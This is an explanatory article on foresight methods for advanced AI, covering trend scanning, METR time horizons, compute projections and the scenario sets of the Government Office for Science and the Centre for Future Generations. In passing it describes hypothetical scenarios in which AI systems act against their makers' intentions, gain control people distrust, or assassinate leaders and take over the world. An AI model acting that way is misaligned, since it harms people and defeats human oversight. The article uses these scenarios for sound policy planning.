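# Scenario planning for advanced AI: trend scanning, critical-uncertainty scenarios and futures wheels

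## What are trend scanning, scenario planning and the futures wheel?

Trend scanning, scenario planning and the futures wheel are three methods of foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. Trend scanning, or horizon scanning, is the systematic collection of evidence about changes under way and early signs of new ones. Scenario planning combines a few large uncertainties into contrasting accounts of how the future could unfold. The futures wheel is a diagram with a change at the centre and its direct and indirect consequences in successive rings. Planners used all three methods on other subjects long before applying them to artificial intelligence (AI).

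### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely an event is, that anyone can later score against the outcome. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could unfold, and its writer does not claim that it will happen.

A forecaster might be asked whether, by the end of 2030, AI systems will be able to finish, on their own, software projects that take a skilled person several weeks. Suppose the answer is "70 per cent". The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. The forecaster scores 0.09 if the systems manage it and 0.49 if they don't. One score means little, but an average over many questions separates good forecasters from poor ones.

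A scenario writer instead supposes that the systems can do this work in 2030 and asks what else would then be true, such as who owns them, whether firms trust them and what has happened to the people who used to write the code. She then writes a second account in which the systems cannot do the work. A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios that together span the main uncertainties. The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government on science, wrote a set of five for policymakers, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems that do not act as their makers intended pose severe risks. The office does not estimate how likely either scenario is.

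*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the Government Office for Science, explains that most forecasting models project past trends forward using a fixed view of how the whole system works, so they become less reliable the further ahead they look and the more the system changes. This is the reason to consider a range of possible futures, which the office pictures as a cone. A line through the middle shows what happens if current trends continue, and the cone widens with time as more futures become possible.

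### Where the methods came from

Scenario planning began at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1960s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell has used it since the 1970s, and Shell's commercial success made the method popular in industry, however much or little scenarios contributed to that success. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) summarizes this history. The Shell method is qualitative and uses stories. Other planners were using scenarios for quantitative forecasting by the 1970s, and combinations of the two approaches became common in the 1980s. Traditional techniques produce two to eight scenarios.

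Jerome Glenn says he devised the futures wheel in 1971, as a student at the Antioch Graduate School of Education, and that it first appeared in print in the spring of 1972, which explains why accounts date it to either year. According to Glenn (2021), in *The Futures Wheel*, workshops at the University of Massachusetts spread the method in the early 1970s, and consultants then took it up to get clients thinking about consequences. A group needs only paper and a pen. They write a trend or event in the middle of the page, then its first-order consequences around it, then the second- and third-order consequences, which are two and three causal steps from the centre.

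### How the methods fit together

Each method can stand alone, but planners often chain them. A full sequence has six steps.

1. Scan for trends, and for weak signals: early and ambiguous signs of a change that may or may not grow into a trend.
2. Pick the critical uncertainties, the factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is highly uncertain.
3. Build scenarios from different states of those factors. Some teams use morphological analysis, in which they list every combination of states and remove the inconsistent ones.
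4. Map the consequences of a change within a scenario, for instance with a futures wheel.
5. Stress-test the plan, which means checking how it would perform in each scenario of the set.
6. Watch for signposts, the observable events or measurements that would show the world moving towards one scenario rather than another.

The order of the steps is flexible, and some can be skipped. One route that the Government Office for Science recommends takes 10 to 20 people through the first five steps over several weeks. A shorter route uses ready-made scenarios and takes 4 to 16 people through futures wheels and stress-testing in a day. Glenn cites a corporate sequence from 1980 that has no scenarios: scan the environment, identify major forces, assess their impacts with a wheel, develop strategies, and monitor. He also suggests drawing a wheel for each driving force while building the scenarios, so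 that they can include the consequences.

Suppose a labour ministry must decide whether to fund courses that turn beginners into programmers. Its trend-scanning team looks at AI's time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For software tasks at 50 per cent success, the time horizon had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, according to measurements by the evaluation organisation METR reported by the Government Office for Science. The ministry picks two critical uncertainties: how fast capability grows, and whether AI replaces workers or assists them. It then borrows three of the office's scenarios: Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, progress continues but people stay involved in most tasks and many new roles appear, while in Transformation Economy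 the same progress pushes people out of most tasks and displaces many workers.

The team draws a wheel for Transformation Economy around "firms stop hiring junior programmers". Graduates choose other careers, university computing departments shrink, and after ten years too few experienced engineers remain to check what the machines produce. The team then stress-tests the courses and finds that they are worthwhile in Slow Burn, need new content in Augmented Growth and leave trainees without work in Transformation Economy. So the ministry funds short courses that it can redirect each year and names two signposts, the number of junior vacancies and the first AI system that reliably finishes a multi-week project.

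### Why people turned to these methods for AI

Expert forecasts about the course of AI differ by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed them for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The report synthesises existing work, and language models drafted most of its prose under the researchers' direction. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The same respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116, even though the two targets sound alike. The wording of a question alone can move the answer by ten to 15 years. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four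 years.

Differences in definitions explain part of this spread. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. If so, a government may have to decide before the experts agree.

Past cases offer limited help because AGI would have no precedent. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, is also a reason to distrust trend lines. If it takes hold, the pace of the past few years may be a poor guide to the next few. Sarma and colleagues still think that the growth of computing power, the flow of investment and the measured gains from training larger models have predictive value, and they recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios.

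The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the predecessor of its 2026 set, makes a practical version of the same argument. It describes five uncertainties that were likely to interact: what the most advanced models would be able to do, who would own them, how safe they would be, how people would use them and what the geopolitical setting would be. One question about ownership is whether open-weight models, which anyone can run or modify because their trained parameters are published, will keep up with the best closed ones. The answer affects competition, crime and the balance of power between states, and a forecast of one quantity would miss most of these effects.

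### Early calls for better methods

Before the chatbot boom, several researchers noticed that people were discussing AI's future with poor tools. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys the tools that were available. Although the chapter is dated 2024, most of its references are from 2018 or earlier, so it is best read as a picture of the field at that time. The table lists seven of the approaches it compares.

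| Way of exploring AI futures | How much existed | Strength | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Too much | Free imagination | Little realism, pull to extremes |
| Work within one discipline | Growing rapidly | Depth of fact and argument | Poor predictions, disagreement that can paralyse |
| Surveys | A few key studies | Snapshot of current beliefs | Poor predictions, misunderstood questions |
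| Interdisciplinary studies | Few, growing rapidly | View of the whole | Groupthink, difficult scoping |
| Extrapolation of data | A few centres | Measurements that few dispute | Feedback and breaks in trend |
| Participatory workshops | None on long-term AI | Expert knowledge plus legitimacy | Heavy demands on time and money |
| Role-play | Few | Joint exploration by those affected | Dependence on who is in the room |

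Avin found no approach better than all the others. He thought realistic role-play, which could draw on data and the other methods, was getting too little attention. His survey led to the role-play exercise *Intelligence Rising*.

Ross Gruetzemacher and his co-authors made a similar argument in three 2019 papers. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed experts about five scenarios in which AI transforms society, whereas earlier surveys had concentrated on human-level AI. The experts' forecasts for the milder scenarios were the earliest and least uncertain, which supports the authors' view that nearer and more understandable futures are easier to forecast.

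Gruetzemacher and Paradice revisited a 2009 workshop where 13 specialists had tried to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. The participants tended to favour routes that suited their own research and could not agree on one, so the organisers settled for a loose map of seven milestones, from learning video games to passing a general employment test. A decade later, Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that progress had arguably covered more than half of that map, but they warned against using this figure to measure progress towards human-level AI.

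They proposed to replace the road with a network in which each node is a scenario and each arrow a causal link. One technique, scenario network mapping, brings about 20 people together for several days and typically yields 30 to 50 scenarios. Another, the fuzzy cognitive map, puts a weight on each arrow so that planners can also run calculations on the network. The authors had not tried either technique on AI. Their best evidence was the failure of the 2009 workshop, which is a reason to try something else but gives little reason to expect these techniques to succeed.

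Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished three levels of change that AI could bring. It might irreversibly alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered war; it might spread through most of life, as electricity did; or it might match the agricultural or industrial revolution. In their 2021 revision, they observed that few explorations of very advanced AI had used rigorous methods from futures studies. They recommended scenario planning and the Delphi technique, in which a panel of experts answers several rounds of questionnaires. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, still listed the most likely scenarios for transformative AI as an open question on which little public work was known.

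### The main doubt

Nobody can score a scenario the way they can score a forecast. The Government Office for Science states that its five scenarios are not predictions, that the real future will contain elements of each, and that the world could move from one to another. Since the scenarios range from a slowdown to a take-off, it is hard to name a level of AI capability in 2030 that would prove the set wrong. It is also hard to show that the exercise did any good. The office's toolkit lists benefits such as avoiding bad ideas and bringing assumptions into the open, but notes that they will be hard to trace back to the futures work. A scenario team may therefore never find out whether its work was insightful or just well written, whereas forecasters can learn from their scores.

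Defenders reply that the purpose of scenarios is preparation. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI the same way, by choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and not yet adequately prepared for. This is a fair account of contingency planning, but planners still have to consider probability, because someone must judge which scenarios are plausible, and money spent on one contingency is not available for another.

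The defenders are more persuasive about the weaknesses of forecasting. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2047 may not be scored for two decades, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A minister also learns little from a bare probability about whether a given policy would change it. They therefore suggest conditional forecasts, which state how the outlook shifts under different choices, together with concrete triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. The labour ministry could do the same on a small scale by writing down that the Transformation Economy scenario implies a halving of junior programming vacancies by 2028. The scenario as a whole would still have no score, but anyone could check that prediction in 2028 by counting the vacancies.

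## How are trends in AI found and turned into material for scenarios?

Scenario teams scan for trends, sort what they find and keep the few developments that matter most to the decision. For AI, much of the evidence is numerical, because researchers regularly measure what AI systems can do, how much computing power goes into them and how many people use them. These trends are easy to extend to 2030, but a small change in the assumed growth rate produces a very different projection.

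### What a scan collects

Trends make up most of a scan because they already show up in data. The team also records weak signals and unlikely events that would have large effects.

A new AI release can lead writers to revise a scenario. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent, according to the Government Office for Science. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, was then writing a set of AI scenarios. Its team took DeepSeek's release and other strong open-weight models from China as signs that the American lead might narrow and that AI research might spread across many developers, so they changed an ending of their fastest scenario. After publication, the team was still tracking capabilities and revisiting its assumptions, according to a July 2026 grant report on Manifund's *AI scenarios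 for EU policymakers* page.

The Government Office for Science suggests that policymakers look for unlikely events by supposing the opposite of what they expect, so that a policy fails, a trend stops or an unexpected event happens. In one of its examples, safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general system for every use. In another, the big technology companies fall behind the frontier and do not catch up.

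The team then sorts the entries by importance and uncertainty. Important developments that are fairly certain belong in every scenario, while important ones that are very uncertain should differ between scenarios. The team can drop the unimportant ones or just watch them. A trend can be certain in one respect and uncertain in another. In the office's 2026 set, even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so capability improves in all five scenarios and only the pace varies.

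The sorting also depends on who will use the scenarios. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set, it treated high AI capability as a given because it wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI.

### The measures behind AI scans

Scenario teams use METR's time horizon as one measure of AI capability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws on more than a hundred software tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, lets AI agents attempt it, and fits a curve relating task length to an agent's chance of success. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert about 12 hours, and the agent may finish them much sooner.

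The Government Office for Science puts the time horizon in March 2024 at about 4 minutes. The rise to 12 hours by February 2026 implies a doubling roughly every three months. But the annex of the same publication gives a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate from a longer run of data. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, describes the same acceleration, from about threefold growth a year before 2024 to about tenfold since.

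Some of the apparent acceleration came from a change in how it was measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a revised set of tasks, which included more long tasks and left out some flawed ones. Most new values fell within the old margins of error, but the estimated trend became much steeper. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, soon gave the switch to the new version as one reason for forecasting an earlier date for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

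Time horizons cover only part of what scenario writers want to know. Software tasks are well structured and easy to check, and the Government Office for Science warns that success on them does not directly measure performance on messier work or how fast organisations will adopt the systems.

Computing power, or compute, is easier to count. The research institute Epoch AI found in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. Algorithms also improve about threefold a year, according to background research by the Centre for Future Generations, so each unit of compute achieves more. Multiplying the two gives a twelvefold yearly gain in effective compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if current trends hold, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it was written and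 require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

There are physical reasons to expect growth in training compute to slow. Developers can increase the compute in a training run by using more hardware or running it for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the hardware's computing power grows about 2.4 times a year, and considers runs of more than a year unlikely. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute should fall towards the rate at which developers add chips. Developers could still use a larger share of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates is equivalent to 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. But that share can keep growing for only a few years before further scaling would need an economic transformation.

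The Government Office for Science notes that growth in compute may explain much of the rise in time horizons. If so, a planner who treats the capability and compute trends as independent signs of rapid progress is partly counting the same evidence twice.

Adoption figures measure how widely AI is used. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025, to about 800 million. This count is a poor guide to how much autonomy people give these systems, because it includes both someone who asks for a recipe and an accountant who delegates a day's work.

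Employment data is even harder to interpret. CFG defined AI job loss as AI raising American unemployment at least five percentage points above the baseline. Unemployment figures come out every month, but nobody observes the baseline, which is what unemployment would have been without AI. Even within one occupation, changes in how people work can make a measure unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many software developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to estimate AI's benefit from the time each task takes.

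### Extending a trend to the end of 2029

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of trend matters. If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, then

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months).

If the horizon doubles every seven months from 12 hours in February 2026, it will double about 6.6 times in the 46 months to December 2029. That is a 95-fold increase to about 1,140 hours, or a little over half a year of full-time work for one person. If it doubles every four months, which is somewhat slower than the tenfold yearly growth in the forum post, it will double 11.5 times and reach about 34,800 hours, or more than 17 years of full-time work.

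The starting value matters much less than the rate. If the true figure for February 2026 was 6 hours, both results halve, which amounts to a delay of one doubling. But the three-month difference in doubling time changes the result thirtyfold.

The two rates rest on different accounts of what drives progress, and neither account supports a middle figure such as 6,300 hours. The forum post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A developer can quickly multiply a small budget for such training, but not one that is already a large part of the total. The case for a fast pace relies on AI speeding up AI research. The Government Office for Science, citing the UK AI Security Institute, describes a loop in which each generation of systems helps to train the next and each cycle is shorter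 than the last.

A system with a horizon of half a year could take over a large piece of one engineer's work, while one with a horizon of 17 years could take on a project that now occupies a team of 17 for a year. A government that prepared only for the first system would have the wrong rules, training courses and security measures for the second. Scenario teams therefore write a separate account for each pace of progress and work out what else would be true in it.

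The office's 2026 set has three such paces. In the slow case, AI systems complete software tasks in 2030 that would take an experienced person days. If "days" means a 40-hour week, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about 26 months. In the middle case, the tasks could take a month or longer, a length the seven-month trend reaches around April 2028 and the four-month trend around May 2027. In the fast case, there is no limit on length. These comparisons are rough, because a time horizon allows for failure half the time, and the office says its trajectories are not a simple extrapolation of any benchmark. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) has an even wider range, in which progress could plausibly stall at about today's level, slow, continue or accelerate.

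### When a measure reaches its ceiling

METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, both the seven-month and four-month trends pass 16 hours by May 2026. After that, planners can no longer use new data from this measure to determine which trend the world is following.

The task set has too few long tasks. Once a system completes nearly everything in the set, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures, and one flawed task can change the estimate a lot. The evaluator can then be sure only of a minimum horizon. If someone plots these minimums as ordinary measurements, the line flattens and progress appears to have slowed, even if systems are improving as fast as before. A government watching that chart for signs of the slow scenario would wrongly conclude that it was happening.

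Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they are expensive because someone has to establish how long a skilled person needs for each one. The 80 per cent horizon is less affected by the ceiling because it is shorter and so stays within the range of the tasks for longer. Many tests can also be combined on one scale, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index, so that losing any single test matters less. The combined scale still needs some tests that the best systems have not mastered, and its points are harder than a 12-hour task to translate into a job that a minister would recognise.

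### How CFG put numbers on its scenarios

Some teams turn a trend into scenarios by varying its inputs. Epoch AI did this when it projected how many models would exceed given levels of training compute. It split model production into six inputs and varied some of them, such as spending on the largest training run, to get conservative, median and aggressive scenarios.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with five storylines, then chose numbers to suit each one. The storylines, published in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), range from the Plateau, where larger models stop bringing much improvement, to Take-off, where AI automates AI research. For compute, CFG projected the largest training run of each year in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. The baseline is xAI's model Grok 3, which CFG counts as the largest run of 2024,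 at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

From there, compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the Plateau, 3 in Big AI, 3.25 in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5 in Take-off. CFG expects shortages of electricity, chips and data, along with communication delays inside huge data centres, to slow this growth. It therefore multiplies the rate each year by 0.7 in the Plateau, 0.8 in Big AI, 0.85 in Diplomacy, 0.875 in Arms Race and 0.9 in Take-off.

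CFG's description of the method does not make clear what the multiplier applies to. It could apply to the whole growth factor, so the Plateau's 2.5 becomes 1.75, then 1.23, then 0.86. Or it could apply only to the increase, so growth of 150 per cent becomes 105, then 74, then 51 per cent. The table shows both versions for two scenarios, in units of 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming the full growth factor applies in 2025.

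| Year | Plateau, whole factor reduced | Plateau, only the increase reduced | Take-off, whole factor reduced | Take-off, only the increase reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2026 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 2027 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 14 | 16 |
| 2028 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 37 | 45 |

A few figures in the storylines can be checked against both versions. In the Plateau, the largest public models have used well over 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, which is compatible with both. In Take-off, the flagship models pass 10²⁹ FLOP by the summer of 2028, more than twice the highest value in the table, so this storyline fits neither version. Even if compute grew 3.5-fold every year with no reduction, the largest run would reach only 6.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. Take-off's total includes many later rounds of training, which may explain part of the difference. CFG, following Epoch AI, uses 10²⁹ FLOP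 as an upper bound for a training run from scratch in 2030, two years after Take-off reaches that level.

CFG advises readers to compare the scenarios with each other and not to rely on single values. The scenarios rank the same in both versions, but the gap between them differs. By 2028, the largest run in Take-off is about 17 times the largest in the Plateau if the whole factor shrinks, and about 7 times if only the increase shrinks. An official planning electricity supply would need to know which version CFG meant.

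CFG measured automated AI research with RE-Bench, a METR test in which AI systems and human experts attempt the same seven machine-learning research tasks. A score of 0 matches the starting solution and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best result in the original 2024 paper was 0.75. CFG adds roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in its gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in its fast ones, with exceptions for dramatic events. One exception is the start of the Take-off scenario, where the 2025 score is 1.21, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. This is 0.46 above the 2024 result, about twice the usual yearly increase in a fast scenario.

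This measure also has a ceiling. CFG expects scores to level off at around 1.7, when AI research is fully automated, and superintelligent systems to score only about 0.1 higher. From 2029 the scores are identical in the two endings of Take-off, even though in one people live in growing abundance and most countries have a universal basic income, while in the other AI systems assassinate political leaders and take control of the world.

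### What scans miss

Teams tend to scan what is already measured, and the social effects of AI are measured less regularly than compute. Loneliness, job quality and pupils' engagement with school could all change a great deal before any standard statistic shows it. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its critical uncertainties do not focus explicitly on such effects, but its narratives include them. In Slow Burn, for example, many young people come to depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, but none of the set's six scores would show this.

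This gap can also distort the technical projections. The office warns that public trust could be among the most important influences on adoption. If so, a team that closely tracks chips and test scores but doesn't measure trust could badly misjudge how much people will use AI in 2030, even if it correctly predicts what AI will be able to do.

Some social changes would be fairly easy to track. CFG defined a public backlash as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, which a polling company could check every year. But the team treated backlash as a background cause rather than a core factor, and published projections only for compute and automated research.

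## How are critical uncertainties chosen and combined into scenarios?

After a scan has produced a list of important and uncertain factors, the scenario team decides which of them will vary, defines the states each one can take, and chooses which combinations to write up as scenarios. The team can write up every combination of two factors, but nine factors produce hundreds of combinations, so it has to discard nearly all of them. Its reasons for discarding them influence which scenarios remain.

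### The two-by-two matrix

The simplest method uses two critical uncertainties. The team reduces each to two contrasting outcomes, draws the uncertainties as crossing axes and writes a scenario for each of the four quadrants. The labour ministry deciding whether to fund programming courses could use its two uncertainties, the pace of AI progress and the effect of AI on workers, as the axes.

| | AI mostly assists workers | AI mostly replaces workers |
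|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Programmers get better tools and firms keep hiring juniors | Firms cut junior posts in a few exposed trades |
| **Fast progress** | Most office workers direct AI systems and new roles appear | Most office tasks no longer need a person |

A group can draw such a matrix in a morning and remember all four scenarios afterwards. The format also makes the team fill every quadrant, including any it would rather not think about.

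The two axes should be independent. Suppose the ministry had chosen as its axes how widely firms adopt AI and how many workers lose their jobs to it. The Government Office for Science notes that large job losses would require high adoption. The quadrant with low adoption and large job losses would therefore be almost empty, leaving the ministry with three usable scenarios instead of four.

A more serious problem is that a two-factor matrix leaves out other factors that matter. If five factors matter and each has two outcomes, there are 32 combinations, and each quadrant lumps together eight of them. The writer still has to describe the other three factors and may pick whatever outcomes seem to fit. In the ministry's bottom-right quadrant, for instance, the AI systems might belong to two American companies or to thousands of small firms running open-weight models. Tax revenue, and so the money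 available for retraining, could differ greatly between these two worlds, even though both fall in the same quadrant.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis can handle more than two factors, which is why CFG chose it. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the factors.
2. Define the possible states of each factor.
3. List every combination that takes one state from each factor.
4. Compare the states in pairs, and delete every combination that contains an inconsistent pair.
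5. Choose a few contrasting combinations from those that remain, and write a story for each.

If the ministry adds adoption as a third factor, with the states "narrow" and "wide", it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If it then decides that narrow adoption and the replacement of most workers cannot go together, it removes the two combinations that contain both, one with slow progress and one with fast progress, and six remain.

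When there are many factors, checking pairs of states takes less work than checking every full combination. Nine factors with two states each produce 512 combinations but only 144 pairs. Five such factors produce 32 combinations and 40 pairs, so checking pairs does not save work. Even so, rejecting one pair rules out a quarter of all combinations when each factor has two states. Pairwise checks can miss a conflict that arises only when three states occur together, so some teams also check triplets.

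Teams reject some pairs because their elements contradict each other by definition. They reject other pairs that are logically possible because they doubt the elements would ever occur together, or because they think a scenario about them would be of little use to its readers. In published AI scenarios, most rejections are for these last two reasons, which are matters of judgment rather than logic.

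### GO-Science in 2023: from 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built its first set of AI scenarios quickly, to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the team used desk research and expert workshops to list 27 smaller uncertainties, such as whether AI systems will improve themselves, how much investment they will attract and how the public will feel about them. The team then grouped these under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. More than 70 experts contributed to the project.

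For each heading, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the high end of capability, an early form of AGI can act without human input, improve itself and set its own goals. At the low end, systems improve gradually and only respond to requests, with a person overseeing them. GO-Science concedes that this split is unrealistically binary, but the team needed it to keep the number of combinations manageable.

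This grouping kept all 27 uncertainties, but it tied together some that can vary independently. At the high end of use, AI is part of daily life, businesses are open about where they use it, and the public feels positive about it. At the low end, all of this is reversed. A world in which people use AI heavily and resent it fits neither end. Yet in one of the five final scenarios, AI Disrupts the Workforce, companies deploy AI across business sectors and face a strong public backlash. The team scored this scenario 3 out of 5 for use.

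Five factors with two outcomes each produce 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and eliminated combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting. When the team wrote the narratives, it replaced each factor's two outcomes with a score from 1 to 5, so that a scenario could also fall between the extremes.

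A matrix of capability and access would have suited this set of scenarios poorly. AI Disrupts the Workforce and another scenario, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, both combine high capability with tightly controlled access, so they would share a quadrant. But the first is mainly a problem for a labour ministry, because companies use capable, narrow systems to automate jobs. The second is mainly a problem for a safety regulator, because general systems spread through the economy and one may have become too general for anyone to evaluate in all its uses.

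The methodology chapter gives the number of combinations at each stage but does not list the rejected pairs, so outsiders cannot tell why 19 combinations were dropped. The gap is most noticeable for global cooperation. Half of the 32 combinations had high cooperation, but none of the five published scenarios scores above 3 for it. The cooperative futures may have failed the consistency check, lost the vote, or been excluded by GO-Science's separate decision to leave out any scenario that was largely benign.

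This decision followed from the purpose of the set, which is to let policymakers try out their own ideas. The scenarios therefore contain no new action by the British government, and most of the experts thought that a good outcome would require government action. GO-Science itself calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. The set leans towards bad outcomes by design, so the number of them does not indicate how likely they are.

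### The 2026 edition: 15,625 possible profiles

For its 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept the five headings, renamed some of them, and added a sixth for labour displacement. This had been part of use, which mixed up how widely people use AI with how AI affects their jobs. The team also moved constraints such as computing power from access to capability, because they affect capability more directly. Both changes separate some of the factors that were grouped together in 2023.

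Each of the six factors has a scale from 1 to 5, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible score profiles. The scales distinguish futures less finely than this number implies, because the report describes only the two ends of each scale. Readers have to guess what separates a 2 from a 3 on security, for example. Using only the ends gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations.

The report says that the new set uses the same methodology as the old one, and it repeats how the team narrowed 32 combinations to 13 and then to five for the old set. It reports no such counts, shortlist or vote for the new set. Its annex, which matches each new scenario with its closest predecessor, suggests that the team worked more directly from the old scenarios. The team rewrote four of them, merged the fifth into one of those four, and added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. It then tested the content in expert workshops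 and peer review.

Revising the scenarios makes sense when departments already use them, because they can carry over some of their earlier work. But the five scenarios of 2026 are therefore based on choices made in 2023, and there is no sign in the report that anyone searched the 15,625 profiles for better ones. The team did fill one gap with Augmented Growth, which has the top score for global cooperation.

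The report also describes how the factors tend to move together. Security tends to fall as capability rises, for example, because safety measures lag behind. Less secure systems should displace fewer workers, because people will supervise them more closely and give them less autonomy.

Treating such tendencies as consistency rules would be dangerous. The Take-Off scenario combines the lowest possible security with the highest possible labour displacement, because competition pushes people to hand over control to systems they have reason to distrust. If the team had made the tendency it had identified into a rule, it would have deleted this scenario, the most alarming in the set.

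### CFG's nine yes-or-no questions

While GO-Science kept many uncertainties by grouping them under broad headings, CFG kept a few and defined them precisely. CFG started with 25 parameters (its published lists name 22) that could change major decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign an international agreement. It then looked for parameters that were in the middle of the chain of cause and effect and as independent of each other as possible, so that each would add something new to the scenarios.

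Ten parameters were excluded as too far upstream, including a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan, which would affect AI mainly through the supply of chips. Three more were excluded as too far downstream, including job loss, which depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become. Each of the remaining nine has a threshold that turns it into a yes-or-no question.

| Core parameter | What "yes" means |
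|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably completes well-defined office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI can make the whole research process at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent misuse on a catastrophic scale |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI true to its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
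| Narrow American lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments run huge projects to beat the other to a decisive advantage |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict the most advanced development |

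The precise definitions let a reader check whether a parameter has come true. But a threshold can exaggerate small differences, as when an American lead of 11 months counts as narrow and one of 13 months does not. Thresholds can also become outdated. The limit for open-weight models is only about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 3, CFG's baseline for 2024. If training compute keeps growing at its recent pace, an open-weight model will probably pass the limit soon, and whether such models exist will no longer be a critical uncertainty.

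The parameters that CFG dropped could still appear as events in a story. For example, an invasion of Taiwan is not one of the nine core parameters, but it occurs in Hot War, one of the endings of the Arms Race scenario.

### From 512 combinations to 210

Nine yes-or-no parameters produce 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team examined pairs and triplets of states, discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and listed four exclusions.

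| Excluded combination | CFG's reason | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no scalable alignment | Misalignment matters less if AI systems are less capable | Relevance |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, without a safety agreement | The two leads cannot coexist while companies lead development | Contradiction |
| Powerful open-weight models, with weak guardrails | Scenarios with misuse matter more to policymakers | Relevance |
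| Escalating US–China rivalry, without automated AI research | Governments would not make AI a security priority without explosive gains | Plausibility |

The effect of these rules is easy to calculate, since the parameters fall into separate groups.

- The first and last rules involve three parameters: automated research, alignment and rivalry. These have eight combinations. All four with automated research survive, but of the four without it, only the one with solved alignment and no rivalry does. That leaves 5/8.
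- The second rule removes one of the eight combinations of front-runner, American lead and agreement. That leaves 7/8.
- The third rule removes one of the four combinations of open-weight models and guardrails. That leaves 3/4.
- No rule mentions economically useful agents, so both of its states remain.

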